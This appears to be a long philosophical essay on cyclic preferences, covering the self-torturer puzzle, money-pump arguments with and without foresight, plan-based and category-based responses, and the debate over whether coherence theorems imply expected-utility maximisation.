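Thomas adds that every spectrum argument has a closely related sorites. For pains, the argument, familiar from Pummer, is that a slight drop in intensity never makes a dangerous pain safe, so even a hangnail must be dangerous. This has the form of a sorites and leads to the same kind of absurdity, but its step premise is not quite an ordinary tolerance principle. Thomas derives the premise from transitivity and the claim that extra duration can always make up for a slight drop in intensity, and grants that it may not be compelling in exactly the same way as the premise about "ecstatic".

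Asgeirsson reports that Temkin also gave a reply in 1996 based on the difference between language and morality. Losing one hair makes no significant difference to whether a man is bald, but this claim is too weak to produce a paradox. The stronger claim that it makes no difference at all would produce one, but it is false. People can accept this correction about "bald" because the meanings of words are a matter of convention. Temkin thinks morality isn't, so there is no similar way out of the spectrum argument.

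On both theories of vagueness, the general tolerance principle is already false, so nobody needs to revise a convention. But Temkin's reply points to a real difficulty about "better". If the word's vagueness came only from unsettled usage, people could answer a hard moral question by deciding to use the word differently. If it came from ignorance, a great many moral truths would be unknowable, which Russ Shafer-Landau finds implausible. The vagueness might instead belong to the moral facts themselves, but many philosophers doubt that facts can be vague. Thomas replies that moral vagueness seems commonplace whatever one thinks of spectrum arguments, so everyone needs some account of it. The difficulty is smaller for preferences, since people often have unsettled attitudes or do not know their own minds.

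### Whether every step has its own support

Asgeirsson objects that we accept the steps of the two arguments for different reasons. Anyone can see that a million grains make a heap and that 999,999 do. With a borderline pile, looking no longer helps, and the only reason left to call it a heap is that the slightly larger pile was one. Asgeirsson thinks we can consider any turn of the dial by itself and see that the money outweighs the slight increase in pain. "If this turn is worth the money, so is the next" then follows from separate judgements about the two turns, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of those judgements.

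Asgeirsson tests this with Elia Zardini's unusually radical response to the sorites, a logic in which each inference from one pile to the next is valid but a long chain of them need not be. A person who has direct reason to accept a premise has reason to accept what follows from it, but not necessarily what follows from that conclusion. In the sorites, the direct reasons run out among the borderline piles, and soon afterwards there is no reason to accept further conclusions. Asgeirsson argues that the direct reasons never run out in Quinn's and Temkin's arguments, so both remain valid even in this logic.

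An argument by Ruth Chang shows the contrast. Chang concludes that Mozart and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, are comparable in creativity. Chang then argues that a slight improvement to the painter cannot make the two incomparable. Enough slight improvements lead to Michelangelo, so he and Mozart must be comparable too. Only the comparison near the start of this series has clear support of its own, and Zardini's logic blocks the inference to the others.

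Even if each step has its own support, Temkin's argument also needs a chain of inferences to compare the last pain with the first. One must infer that the third pain is worse than the first, use that to infer that the fourth is too, and so on to the end. Eventually these comparisons lack direct support, since people judge the mild pains at the end to be better than the first. So a logic that does not allow long chains of inference seems to block this part of Temkin's argument after all. Quinn's case is less vulnerable to this objection, because the man reaches 1,000 by turning the dial, not by drawing inferences.

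The "outdoes" example also shows that a step can seem to have its own support and still be false. Someone who compares 2,048 hours at intensity 89 with 1,024 hours at 90 sees a pleasure that is almost as intense and lasts twice as long. This seems to be a direct reason to think that the longer pleasure outdoes the shorter one, but it depends on assuming that so small a drop in intensity cannot matter, which is the tolerance principle applied to a single case. Judgements about the dial also depend on tolerance if people accept each turn because the extra pain is too small to matter. The critic has a much stronger case if people have instead weighed the extra pain against the money and found that the money outweighs it, because those judgements are independent of tolerance.

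The last turns are the hardest for Elson's account to explain. Asgeirsson objects that, on this account, the man should not prefer setting 1,000 to setting 999, even though he could not feel the difference and would get another $10,000. We can measure this problem by stretching Elson's curve over Quinn's whole dial, so that fifty of Quinn's settings make up one of Elson's. Each turn then increases the pain by less than 0.6 per cent, and the best setting is 497. The last turn brings 0.1 units of money and adds about 1.8 units of pain, eighteen times as much. Vagueness can explain why the man cannot find the best setting, since the added pain and the added money almost balance around 497, but not why the last turn seems worth taking. That turn is a clear mistake on any reasonable way of making his attitudes precise, so it isn't even nearly true that he should take it.

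Thomas credits a referee, in a note, with the general form of this problem. Suppose that on every precisification, utility rises to a single peak and then falls. If the last turn were an improvement according to most precisifications, utility on those would rise all the way, and 1,000 would be better than 0. So if 0 is definitely better than 1,000, the claims that each turn is an improvement cannot all be nearly true.

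Thomas answers that value could have more than one peak. It could behave as "outdoes" does, falling sharply at one vague point and then rising again. The last turns would then be worth taking, because the man would already have lost what he had below that point, such as a tolerable life. This fits the common judgement that someone in severe pain may accept one more tiny increase for a large sum.

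But the fall has to be very large. Suppose that each turn is a mistake on no more than 1 per cent of the precisifications, all counting equally. On average, a precisification then contains at most ten mistaken turns, which have to outweigh the other 990. If each good turn leaves the man better off by the equivalent of $5,000, the ten bad ones must leave him worse off by the equivalent of almost $5 million, or nearly half a million each. A supervaluationist can say that no particular turn definitely does that much harm, but still has to accept that some slight increase in pain does.

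The sides therefore disagree mainly about whether we have independent reason to accept every turn, including the last ones. Someone who thinks we do can avoid a cycle only by accepting a sudden large loss somewhere on the dial. Someone who finds a smooth curve like Elson's more natural has to say that the last turns are plainly bad bargains and explain their appeal another way. Voorhoeve and Binmore provide such an explanation, since a person who ignores the difference between similar pains will take the money however steep the curve has become. Together, vagueness around the best setting and similarity-based choice beyond it make a more convincing explanation than either does alone.

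Even this combined explanation applies only to what is better or what the man has most reason to prefer. If he would accept each offer, then in an ordinary sense he prefers each setting to the one below, and no theory of vagueness makes that false. Tenenbaum and Raffman make this objection to Voorhoeve and Binmore. They say that the man's preferences determine which exchanges of pain for money are acceptable to him, and so are not a method for discovering this. A defender can reply that the man's choices express deeper attitudes imperfectly, but must then explain what makes one rate of exchange correct for him.

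The diagnosis does not apply to the smoker's case. Each of her cigarettes gives the same pleasure and carries the same risk, so "worth smoking" cannot be true of the first and false of a later one, no matter how vague "too many cigarettes" is.

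## Whether cyclic preferences lead an agent to a worse outcome

All these explanations may fail for some cycles, as they seem to for the smoker's. A defender of transitivity can still argue that anyone who acts on a cycle will do badly by her own standards. The best-known argument of this kind uses a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable given the agent's preferences but together leave her paying for something she could have kept for free.

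### The dean's three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first such example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. As Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

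The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets a better title for only slightly less pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

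Gustafsson is not sure that the three authors wanted to show that she loses money. They may have meant only that someone with this cycle would regret any contract she chose, since she would prefer another to it. The pump supports the more serious charge that she ends up with A⁻, which is contract A with a little less money, when she could have kept A. A⁻ is worse than A in one respect and better in none.

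The self-torturer's case differs somewhat, because setting 1,000 gives him more pain than setting 0 but also more money. He prefers 0 to 1,000, but his preferences are cyclic, so for every setting there is another he prefers. That preference alone therefore cannot be what is wrong with ending up at 1,000. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls it very misleading to say that the puzzle is how rational choices lead him to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he began with. He would become a money pump only if someone let him pay to go back.

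### Looking ahead

The dean's scheme works on a candidate who considers each trade as if it were the last. In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that someone who foresees the whole series can refuse to take part. Suppose she knows that the dean will offer her C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and that the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She can use backward induction, which means working out what she would choose at every later point and using that to choose now.

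At the third offer she would take A⁻, since she prefers it to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers C to that, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between C and A. She accepts it, keeps C and pays nothing.

In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this defence in *Money Pump with Foresight*, where the exploiter is persistent. In the version that Gustafsson gives, the dean makes three offers in all and repeats any that she refuses. Whatever she holds at the last offer, she will exchange it for the contract she prefers to it. This is how she reasons about the earlier ones:

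- If she has accepted the first offer, she holds C. Accepting the second leads to A⁻. If she refuses, the dean offers B again and she takes it. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she would accept.
- If she has refused the first offer, she still holds A. Accepting C now leads to B at the last offer, and refusing again leads to C. She prefers B to C, so she would end up with B.

The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and B. Because she foresees this, she accepts, makes all three trades and ends up with A⁻, at a loss.

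This reasoning has a weak point that Ken Binmore noticed in backward induction generally. The candidate has to predict what she would do after refusing the first offer, although refusing it would be irrational. If she had just chosen irrationally, she might have little reason to trust herself to choose well afterwards. If she expects to blunder later, the calculation can give a different result.

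Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Their dean begins by asking for a small payment to leave the candidate with contract A and end the talks. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers C for A. She would take C at the third offer, so the second is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is therefore a choice between B and A⁻ (A minus the payment), and she pays. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

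At every point here, backward induction recommends a move that ends the talks. The argument therefore requires only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. It also works for a cycle of any length. If her preferences would stay the same when a penny was added to each option, a longer version can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

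### What the argument assumes

The step from this story to a verdict on her preferences needs further premises, which Gustafsson sets out. The main ones are:

- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers some slightly worse version of A to B.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what one can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this principle decision-tree separability.
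- If a set of preferences forces someone to be irrational in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Given the last premise, it does not matter that such deans are rare, because Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on her luck in whom she meets. Since he is not arguing that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects, Tversky's remark that the world is not out to exploit people who use approximations is no objection to him. But the money pump gives no grounds for predicting that people with cyclic preferences will end up poor.

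Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, stresses a long-standing objection to the money-pump argument, that a person might escape exploitation and still have whatever flaw made her exploitable. Levy argues that a newer version of the argument, which doesn't require a series of trades over time, faces parallel objections. An agent's success in avoiding money pumps therefore doesn't by itself show that her preferences are free of cycles, since she may have cyclic preferences and have learned not to act on them.

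The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that the money pump works only if the agent's past trades do not affect what she wants now. She might prefer A⁻ to B in general, but not when she could have kept A for free. Gustafsson replies that if there were no limit on how finely we could distinguish outcomes, nothing would count as violating any requirement of rationality. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

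In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Arif Ahmed (2016) accepts both the cycle and the aim of avoiding exploitation, and defends agents who regulate themselves. As Gustafsson describes the policy, such an agent avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked from the full list at the start. Given a free choice among A, A⁻, B and C, the candidate would never pick A⁻, because A is better than A⁻ and better than everything A⁻ is better than, so she refuses to pay the dean.

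Gustafsson objects that the reasoning that led her to pay is still available to her, and nothing in self-regulation shows where it goes wrong. He also describes a money pump that works even if she self-regulates. In a version with dollar amounts, she holds a ticket with an equal chance of winning contract A, B or C. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it, for $2, and she will accept. These exchanges turn A into C, B into A and C into B, so she would still have an equal chance of each contract but would be $2 poorer. She would rather pay the dean $1 before the draw not to make the offer. Self-regulation cannot prevent this, because it rules out a bad result only if she can avoid it, and she foresees only two results, both worse than keeping the ticket and paying nothing.

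Given her cyclic preferences, she would pay before the ticket's draw to prevent an exchange that she will want to make afterwards, whatever the result.

### The dial with four settings

In the smaller version of Alice's dial, the outcome depends a lot on how she chooses. She finds one or two turns worth the money but not three, so she prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to both 0 and 1, and 3 to both 1 and 2, but 0 to 3. As in Quinn's case, she can only stay where she is or move up by one.

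| Way of choosing | Where she stops | Settings she likes more |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 3 | 0 |
| Backward induction | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Keeping to a plan to stop at 1 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Keeping to a plan to stop at 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Never taking a setting she likes less than one she has left behind | 2 | 3 |

The agent who reasons by backward induction works out that from setting 2 she would go on to 3, and that from setting 1 she would therefore also end up at 3. Her first choice is then between 0 and 3, so she stays at 0. She would rather be at 1 or 2, and only her own later choices would prevent her from stopping there.

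Neither result is exploitation in Gustafsson's sense. The one-step agent at 3 still has the 7.5 units of money she received, and the backward inducer at 0 has paid nothing. The one-step agent would be exploited if someone then let her buy her way back, because she would return all 7.5 units and pay up to 1.5 more.

Gustafsson also has a reason not to treat a missed opportunity as a sign of irrationality, since people with transitive preferences can miss opportunities too. Suppose a person with such preferences gets an endless series of offers, each adding to her money. She may stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she loses everything and pays a penalty. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. So the backward inducer's failure to reach 1 or 2 is a poor result, but it does not by itself show that her preferences are irrational.

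Some critics would say that the one-step agent has not gone wrong either. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that someone with cyclic preferences can make each choice that her preferences dictate. If she ends up somewhere she would gladly pay to leave, that just follows from the structure of her preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer also has attitudes to the whole series. If he could choose any setting at once, he would never choose the last.

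Temkin gives a different answer to the money pump. He blames a rule that Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, calls local maximisation, which tells an agent to take the best option in front of her at each moment. The rule is bad even for people with transitive preferences, since nobody who followed it would give up smoking or study for an exam. But looking through the whole series for an option that no other beats does not help, because Alice's dial, like Handfield's twelve pains, has no such option. A rule of choosing an unbeaten option therefore gives her no reason to stop at any particular setting.

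The last rule in the table does give her one. It forbids an agent to take an option she likes less than something she could have had earlier and can no longer get. Alice may go to 1 and then to 2, since she likes each more than everything she has left behind, but she may not go on to 3, because she likes 0 more. The rule also protects the candidate from the dean who asks for payment first. If she refuses to pay, the rule forbids her to take B, which she likes less than A⁻, and once she has refused B, it forbids her to take C. She foresees that she will keep A, so she does not pay.

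But the rule does not protect her in the case of the ticket. Suppose she refuses to pay the $1 and wins A. Paying would have left her with A and $1 less, and she would rather have C and $2 less than that. The rule therefore allows the exchange after every draw. She can foresee this, so she pays the $1 after all.

The rule's success on the dial also depends on the order of the settings. Suppose that Alice had to choose first between two pairs, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and then pick a setting from her pair. If she takes the first pair, she likes 0 less than the 1 she has given up, and 2 less than the 3. If she takes the second, she likes 1 less than the 2 she has given up, and 3 less than the 0. She breaks the rule whichever setting she picks, so cyclic preferences can leave even this cautious agent with no acceptable choice.

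### Keeping to a plan

Quinn's advice to choose a reasonable plan and keep to it is an example of resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even when a later preference, taken alone, favours departing from it. In Quinn's view, a reasonable plan still binds a person if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it, including what he would prefer later. The self-torturer knew from the start that he would want to go one setting further, so that desire gives him no new reason to change his mind.

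Gustafsson asks what the plan can mean to him once he gets there. In the case of Alice, her reason for planning to stop at 2 was that she preferred 2 to staying at 0. At 2, however, the alternative is no longer 0 but 3, and she prefers 3. He considers several ways in which she might stop all the same:

- She might act against her preference. If that preference takes account of everything she cares about, Gustafsson thinks that acting against it is irrational.
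- She might have changed her preferences when she adopted the plan, so that she now likes 2 more than 3. But if she has to give up the cycle to stay out of trouble, that supports the case against the cycle.
- Her plan might make it impossible for her to turn the dial again. She would then have had an option at the start, locking the dial, that Quinn's story does not include.
- She might care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson sees no reason why a past decision should matter to her for its own sake.

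Michael Bratman instead gives the self-torturer a forward-looking reason to stop. He holds that a person should not abandon a plan if he can expect to regret doing so. Suppose the man planned to stop at setting 25. Bratman argues that if he goes on, he will have no better reason to stop at any later setting, so he should expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman do not see why he should expect to reach the end of the dial. A rational man knows that the end is unacceptable, so he can expect to stop before it. If he goes on to 26 and stops, he has an acceptable level of pain and more money than he planned, and it is hard to say what he did wrong. Bratman's reason for keeping to a plan also fails on a short dial. If Alice abandons a plan to stop at 2, she slides only as far as 3, and she still prefers 3 to 2 once she is there, so she has nothing to regret about the last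 turn.

White's more general objection is that a broken plan cannot explain what is irrational about the self-torturer's choices. Imagine a self-torturer who makes no plan, assumes that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and goes on taking the money until he reaches setting 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, although he has broken no plan. His failure to make a plan doesn't explain the irrationality either, because another man who also made no plan, but happened to stop at a reasonable setting, would have avoided it.

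### Permission to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own account does not require a plan. It starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer has to spend many hours on a book, but no particular minute of work is necessary to finish it. She may prefer to read one more newspaper article before working, and doing so would not stop her from finishing. But if she acted on every such preference, she would never finish the book.

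They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Someone who has passed six without stopping must go into the seventh to get milk. A writer has no such last chance, because at every moment she could put off work a little longer and still finish.

They conclude from this that a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and permits her to work on it at particular moments even when she would prefer to do something else. She can therefore be irrational over a year without being irrational at any moment in it, which they call top-down irrationality.

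The self-torturer has the vague project of living a life relatively free of pain, which permits him to refuse the money. But if he refused it from the start, he would fail in his other project of making enough money, so he should refuse only later. He may stop at any point that leaves him with acceptable amounts of money and freedom from pain. A man like Barry, who faces only one injection, has no such permission, because a single refusal is not part of any pattern that his project needs. He should take the money. On this account, the same exchange can be right when offered alone but optional when it is part of a series.

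White objects that the account leaves unclear when the permission applies. Suppose you are writing an article in your office when a nearby nuclear plant starts to leak radiation. Typing is the kind of action your article needs, but your deadline is far off and you could easily work at home. Staying would shorten your life considerably, and leaving would not harm the article. You are surely not permitted to stay and type. The natural explanation is that you must take an option that does a lot for one project when the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any. But that principle would also require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

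Tenenbaum and Raffman say that such permissions have limits, since nobody may go on typing while a loved one is in a burning building. But they give no general account of the limits that would distinguish the leaking plant from the dial, and they offer the self-torturer no method for finding the moment to stop. They compare him to someone who surfs the web during a break from an important memo and simply stops in time to finish it. This fairly describes how people often manage, but it leaves open what would count as "in time" for the self-torturer.

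Under White's solution, the self-torturer may turn the dial only if that turn could have been part of a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. To choose the plan, White borrows Erik Carlson's proposal that the self-torturer stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. On Alice's dial, that setting is 2.

If he cannot tell which of two close settings he prefers, he should consider settings further apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. He might find that he prefers 300 to everything before it on this list, but that 350 is definitely worse than one of the earlier settings. He should then stop at 300.

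This advice is as general as White wants. It applies to people without plans, and it lets a man whose only choice is between 799 and 800 take the money. It also gives Alice a reason to stop, because the next setting does not compare well with those she could have had. White restricts the advice to cases where a person knew enough at the start to plan and nothing unexpected has happened since. White argues that in those cases the person is responsible for the whole course of action, not just for each step.

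The drawback of this rule is that Alice's choice between 2 and 3 depends on her past. If she had started at 1, the rule would let her go on to 3, because she prefers 3 to both 1 and 2. Two people at setting 2 with the same preferences and options but different pasts would have to choose differently, which Gustafsson's separability principle rules out.

### Terrible, good and fantastic settings

Chrisoula Andreou also accepts the self-torturer's cycle as rational, but thinks that he has more than his preferences to guide him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Andreou writes that some outcomes in a loop of preferences can be acceptable and others unacceptable. *Choosing Well* (2023) develops this idea: people not only prefer some options to others, but also sort options into categories such as "terrible", "good" and "great", which are ordered and do not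 form a cycle. On this account, rationality forbids a series of choices that leaves a person in a lower category than he could have reached.

The self-torturer should therefore stop somewhere in the best category. Wherever he stops, he will prefer the next setting, which Andreou accepts as unavoidable when preferences form a cycle. He can still avoid ending up with something terrible when something great was available.

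This works only if the categories have vague boundaries. If one turn took the man from a clearly great setting to one in a clearly worse category, he would presumably prefer the lower setting, and the cycle would break there. Alice's short dial leaves little room for such vagueness. If 2 is clearly good and 3 clearly terrible, her preference for 3 over 2 looks like a mistake. Her preferences could remain cyclic if 1 is good, 2 is borderline and 3 is terrible, and she could then stop at 1 or 2.

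Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, argues that the standard theory explains the categories better. Like Elson, Budolfson holds that the value of the settings rises to a peak and then falls, even if the peak's location is vague. Economists reason the same way about the best level of pollution. The great settings are near the peak and the terrible ones are far past it, so the categories come from a single transitive ranking. The man's mistake is to prefer every setting to the one below.

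A critic of transitivity can reject this curve for the same reason they can reject Elson's. But Budolfson also considers an example that is harder for the standard theory. A technician sets the dial at the best setting and offers the man $10,000 to turn it once more. The man knows that the next setting is slightly worse for him overall, but accepting may still seem reasonable, since the extra pain seems insignificant and the money does not.

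Budolfson asks what could make that preference rational. A possible answer is that it is rational to prefer one option to another if the first is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any. This principle turns Rubinstein's second stage from a description of how people choose into advice about how they should choose. Many will reject it because using it repeatedly leads to disaster. Andreou could accept it and rely on the categories to prevent the disaster, but would then have to explain why insignificant differences deserve no weight at all.

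Budolfson also doubts that advice to stop in the best range is useful. A person who tries a setting briefly does not learn what it is like to live with that pain for years, or to have that much money while doing so. He suggests that the man should keep going until he can tell he has passed the best setting, and then stop. If Budolfson is right, Andreou is wrong to permit the man to stop early in the best range, before he could know he was in it.

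This advice is sensible if value rises and falls smoothly, because going slightly too far then makes the outcome only slightly worse, but it is dangerous if value can drop sharply at some point, as Thomas suggested it might, because the man can never turn the dial back.

Johanna Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, questions whether the categories are needed. She says that an agent can get the same protection from preferences alone by applying a stricter rule to the whole series. The rule excludes any option that is "covered". An option is covered if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. In the dean's scheme, A covers A⁻. On a long dial, a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money should cover the settings with terrible pain.

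The rule does less well on Alice's dial, where it excludes only setting 1, which 2 covers. It allows her to stop at 0, 2 or 3. If the dial went up to 10 and she weighed pain and money as before, the rule would exclude everything from 5 upwards but still allow 3 and 4, both of which she likes less than 0. So it keeps her from the worst settings, but not from some where she would have done better to stay at 0. Andreou's categories can exclude those too, but only because they add judgements that are not part of her preferences.

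### The preferences or the way of acting on them

On every account that accepts the cycle, the agent should stop at some setting even though she prefers the next one. The accounts give different reasons for this, but on all of them her preference between the two settings in front of her does not always decide what she should do. Gustafsson's argument depends on the opposite assumption. If only the options she can still reach matter, and her preferences settle the choice, she will pay the dean, and the fault must lie in her preferences.

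The money pump therefore shows that three things are incompatible: having cyclic preferences, always acting on one's preference among the remaining options, and never paying for what one could have kept for free. Few people want to give up the third. Brian Hedden comes closest, by comparing a person at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson replies that the players reach that result because they want different things. The candidate wants the same things throughout and knows what she has already chosen, so she should be able to cooperate with herself.

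The case for acting on preferences among the remaining options is that an agent cannot recover the options she has given up. At setting 2, Alice can no longer have 0, so it seems pointless to refuse 3 because 0 was better. This is persuasive for someone with transitive preferences, who would never have moved from 0 to a worse setting by steps she preferred. It is less clear why Alice should accept it. One of her comparisons favours going on and another shows where going on leads, but the principle requires her to ignore the second once 0 is unavailable.

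But if she does take 0 into account, it is hard to say in what sense she still prefers 3 to 2. Perhaps she cares about how a setting compares with everything she could have had, in which case her considered preference at 2 is to stay, and the preferences she acts on do not form a cycle. Or perhaps she prefers 3, all things considered, and refuses it anyway. She then has to explain to Gustafsson how it can be rational to act against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about.

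Thoma gives the most promising explanation, that a preference between whole options can be mistaken by the agent's own standards. People usually derive a preference between two settings from their dislike of pain and their liking for money, and they can get it wrong. What it is rational to choose then depends on those underlying concerns. This would explain why Alice may refuse 3, but it does little to support the view that her cycle is rational, because a person who discovers that a preference misrepresents what she cares about has a reason to correct it.

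The safer conclusion is that it is irrational to follow each cyclic preference in turn while knowing where they lead. It does not follow that the preferences themselves are irrational unless one accepts separability. But a person who keeps them has to let her preferences between distant settings overrule those between neighbouring ones whenever she faces a series of choices. Her preference for setting 3 over setting 2 then decides only what she would do if offered that choice alone.

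## What the coherence theorems assume and what survives without transitivity

A person who lets her preferences between distant options overrule those between neighbouring ones may avoid trouble, but she still has no utility function. This matters most when outcomes are uncertain, because the standard theory of choice under risk multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave that theory its usual foundation in 1944, with a theorem that assumes transitivity.

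### The expected utility theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Two of the four axioms are completeness and the stronger version of transitivity, the one for weak preference. The other two are:

- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
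- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

Independence implies that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. This function has to measure more than the order of the outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 has one of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all the outcomes in the same order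 but raises the second lottery's expected utility to 5, which is higher than the first's.

We can use lotteries to measure how far apart a person's options are on her preference scale. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

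The proof uses transitivity twice. To measure a complicated lottery, we replace each prize with an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. Each replacement leaves the agent indifferent, but we need transitivity to conclude that she is indifferent between the original lottery and the final one, which contains only the best and worst outcomes. We need it again to compare two options on this scale. If X is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, and Y is as good as a 60 per cent chance, we can infer that X ≻ Y only if her preferences are transitive. Alice's method of pricing each setting on her dial against a baseline relied on the same assumption.

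Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* dates the canonical theory of choice from Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences. An agent who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows considers rain more likely. Savage therefore needs transitivity for beliefs as well as for values. If the agent's preferences between such bets formed a cycle, she would consider rain more likely than snow, snow more likely than hail, and hail more likely than rain, and no probabilities could fit those beliefs.

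### Representation and avoidable loss

The coherence theorems are representation theorems, which show that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them. They do not imply that an agent who violates the axioms will suffer for it, which is a separate claim, usually about dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

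The further claim became popular among researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The essay begins with someone who pays a penny to go round a cycle of pizza toppings, and describes this as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". Another example is a trader with 8 apples and 1 orange, who gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky concludes that if your behaviour does not fit expected utility, you must be "visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He acknowledges in a note that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states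 that an agent without a consistent global preference ordering "must be executing dominated strategies".

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that nobody has proved such a theorem. He traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who proposed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook acyclicity for transitivity. Thornley then goes through the theorems people usually cite.

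| Result | Conclusion | Does it assume complete and transitive preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | the agent maximises expected utility, with given probabilities | yes |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | the agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities derived from preferences | yes |
| Cox | degrees of belief behave like probabilities | no, it concerns only beliefs |
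| Dutch book arguments | degrees of belief that break the rules of probability can lead to bets with a sure loss | no, they restrict only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | a policy that is not dominated maximises expected utility for some probabilities | yes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim. Suppose one policy has a utility of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a second has 0 and 4, and a third has 1 in either case. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected utility of 2 whatever the weather, so the third policy is dominated. The third is also never the best policy, since one of the others has an expected utility of at least 2 however likely rain is. But the example starts with utilities, and the theorem can describe policies this way only because it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

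Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a small theorem of his own in the comments on Thornley's post. The theorem assigns a number to any switch between two possible worlds, representing how much the agent would pay to make it. It assumes that no series of switches returns her to where she started after a net payment. Then, if she would pay to move from a first world to a second and from the second to a third, she would move from the third back to the first only if someone paid her.

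Thornley accepts the proof but says that it establishes only acyclicity, while the expected utility theorem needs transitivity of weak preference. Shah's premise seems to rule out more than cyclic preferences. The coffee drinker, for example, is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers C to A. She would pay to exchange A for C, then exchange C for B and B for A at no charge. She would end up with A again, having lost the payment, so the premise excludes her preferences too, although they are acyclic. This is because Shah gives every switch a price, which assumes completeness, as he acknowledges.

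Shah and Thornley agree on most of the mathematics by the end of their exchange. Shah accepts that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense but finds the definition odd, since people seldom list every assumption when they describe a theorem in ordinary English. Thornley thinks completeness is too doubtful an assumption to leave out.

### How far the objection extends to transitivity

Completeness matters here because a small addition to one option can turn indifference into strict preference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between A and C. If someone adds a cent to C, she prefers the improved C to A. If her preference for B over C is worth more than a cent, she still prefers B to the improved C, so her strict preferences form a cycle. With complete preferences, small additions like this can turn other failures of transitivity into cycles too.

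This does not work if she has a gap in her preferences, because an extra cent may not change her mind. Suppose she prefers A to the slightly worse A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. Someone can try to exploit this gap directly by offering her B for A and then A⁻ for B. She might accept both trades, but nothing forces her to accept the second. Thornley recommends the rule that stopped Alice at setting 2, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has traded A for B, she refuses to trade B for A⁻.

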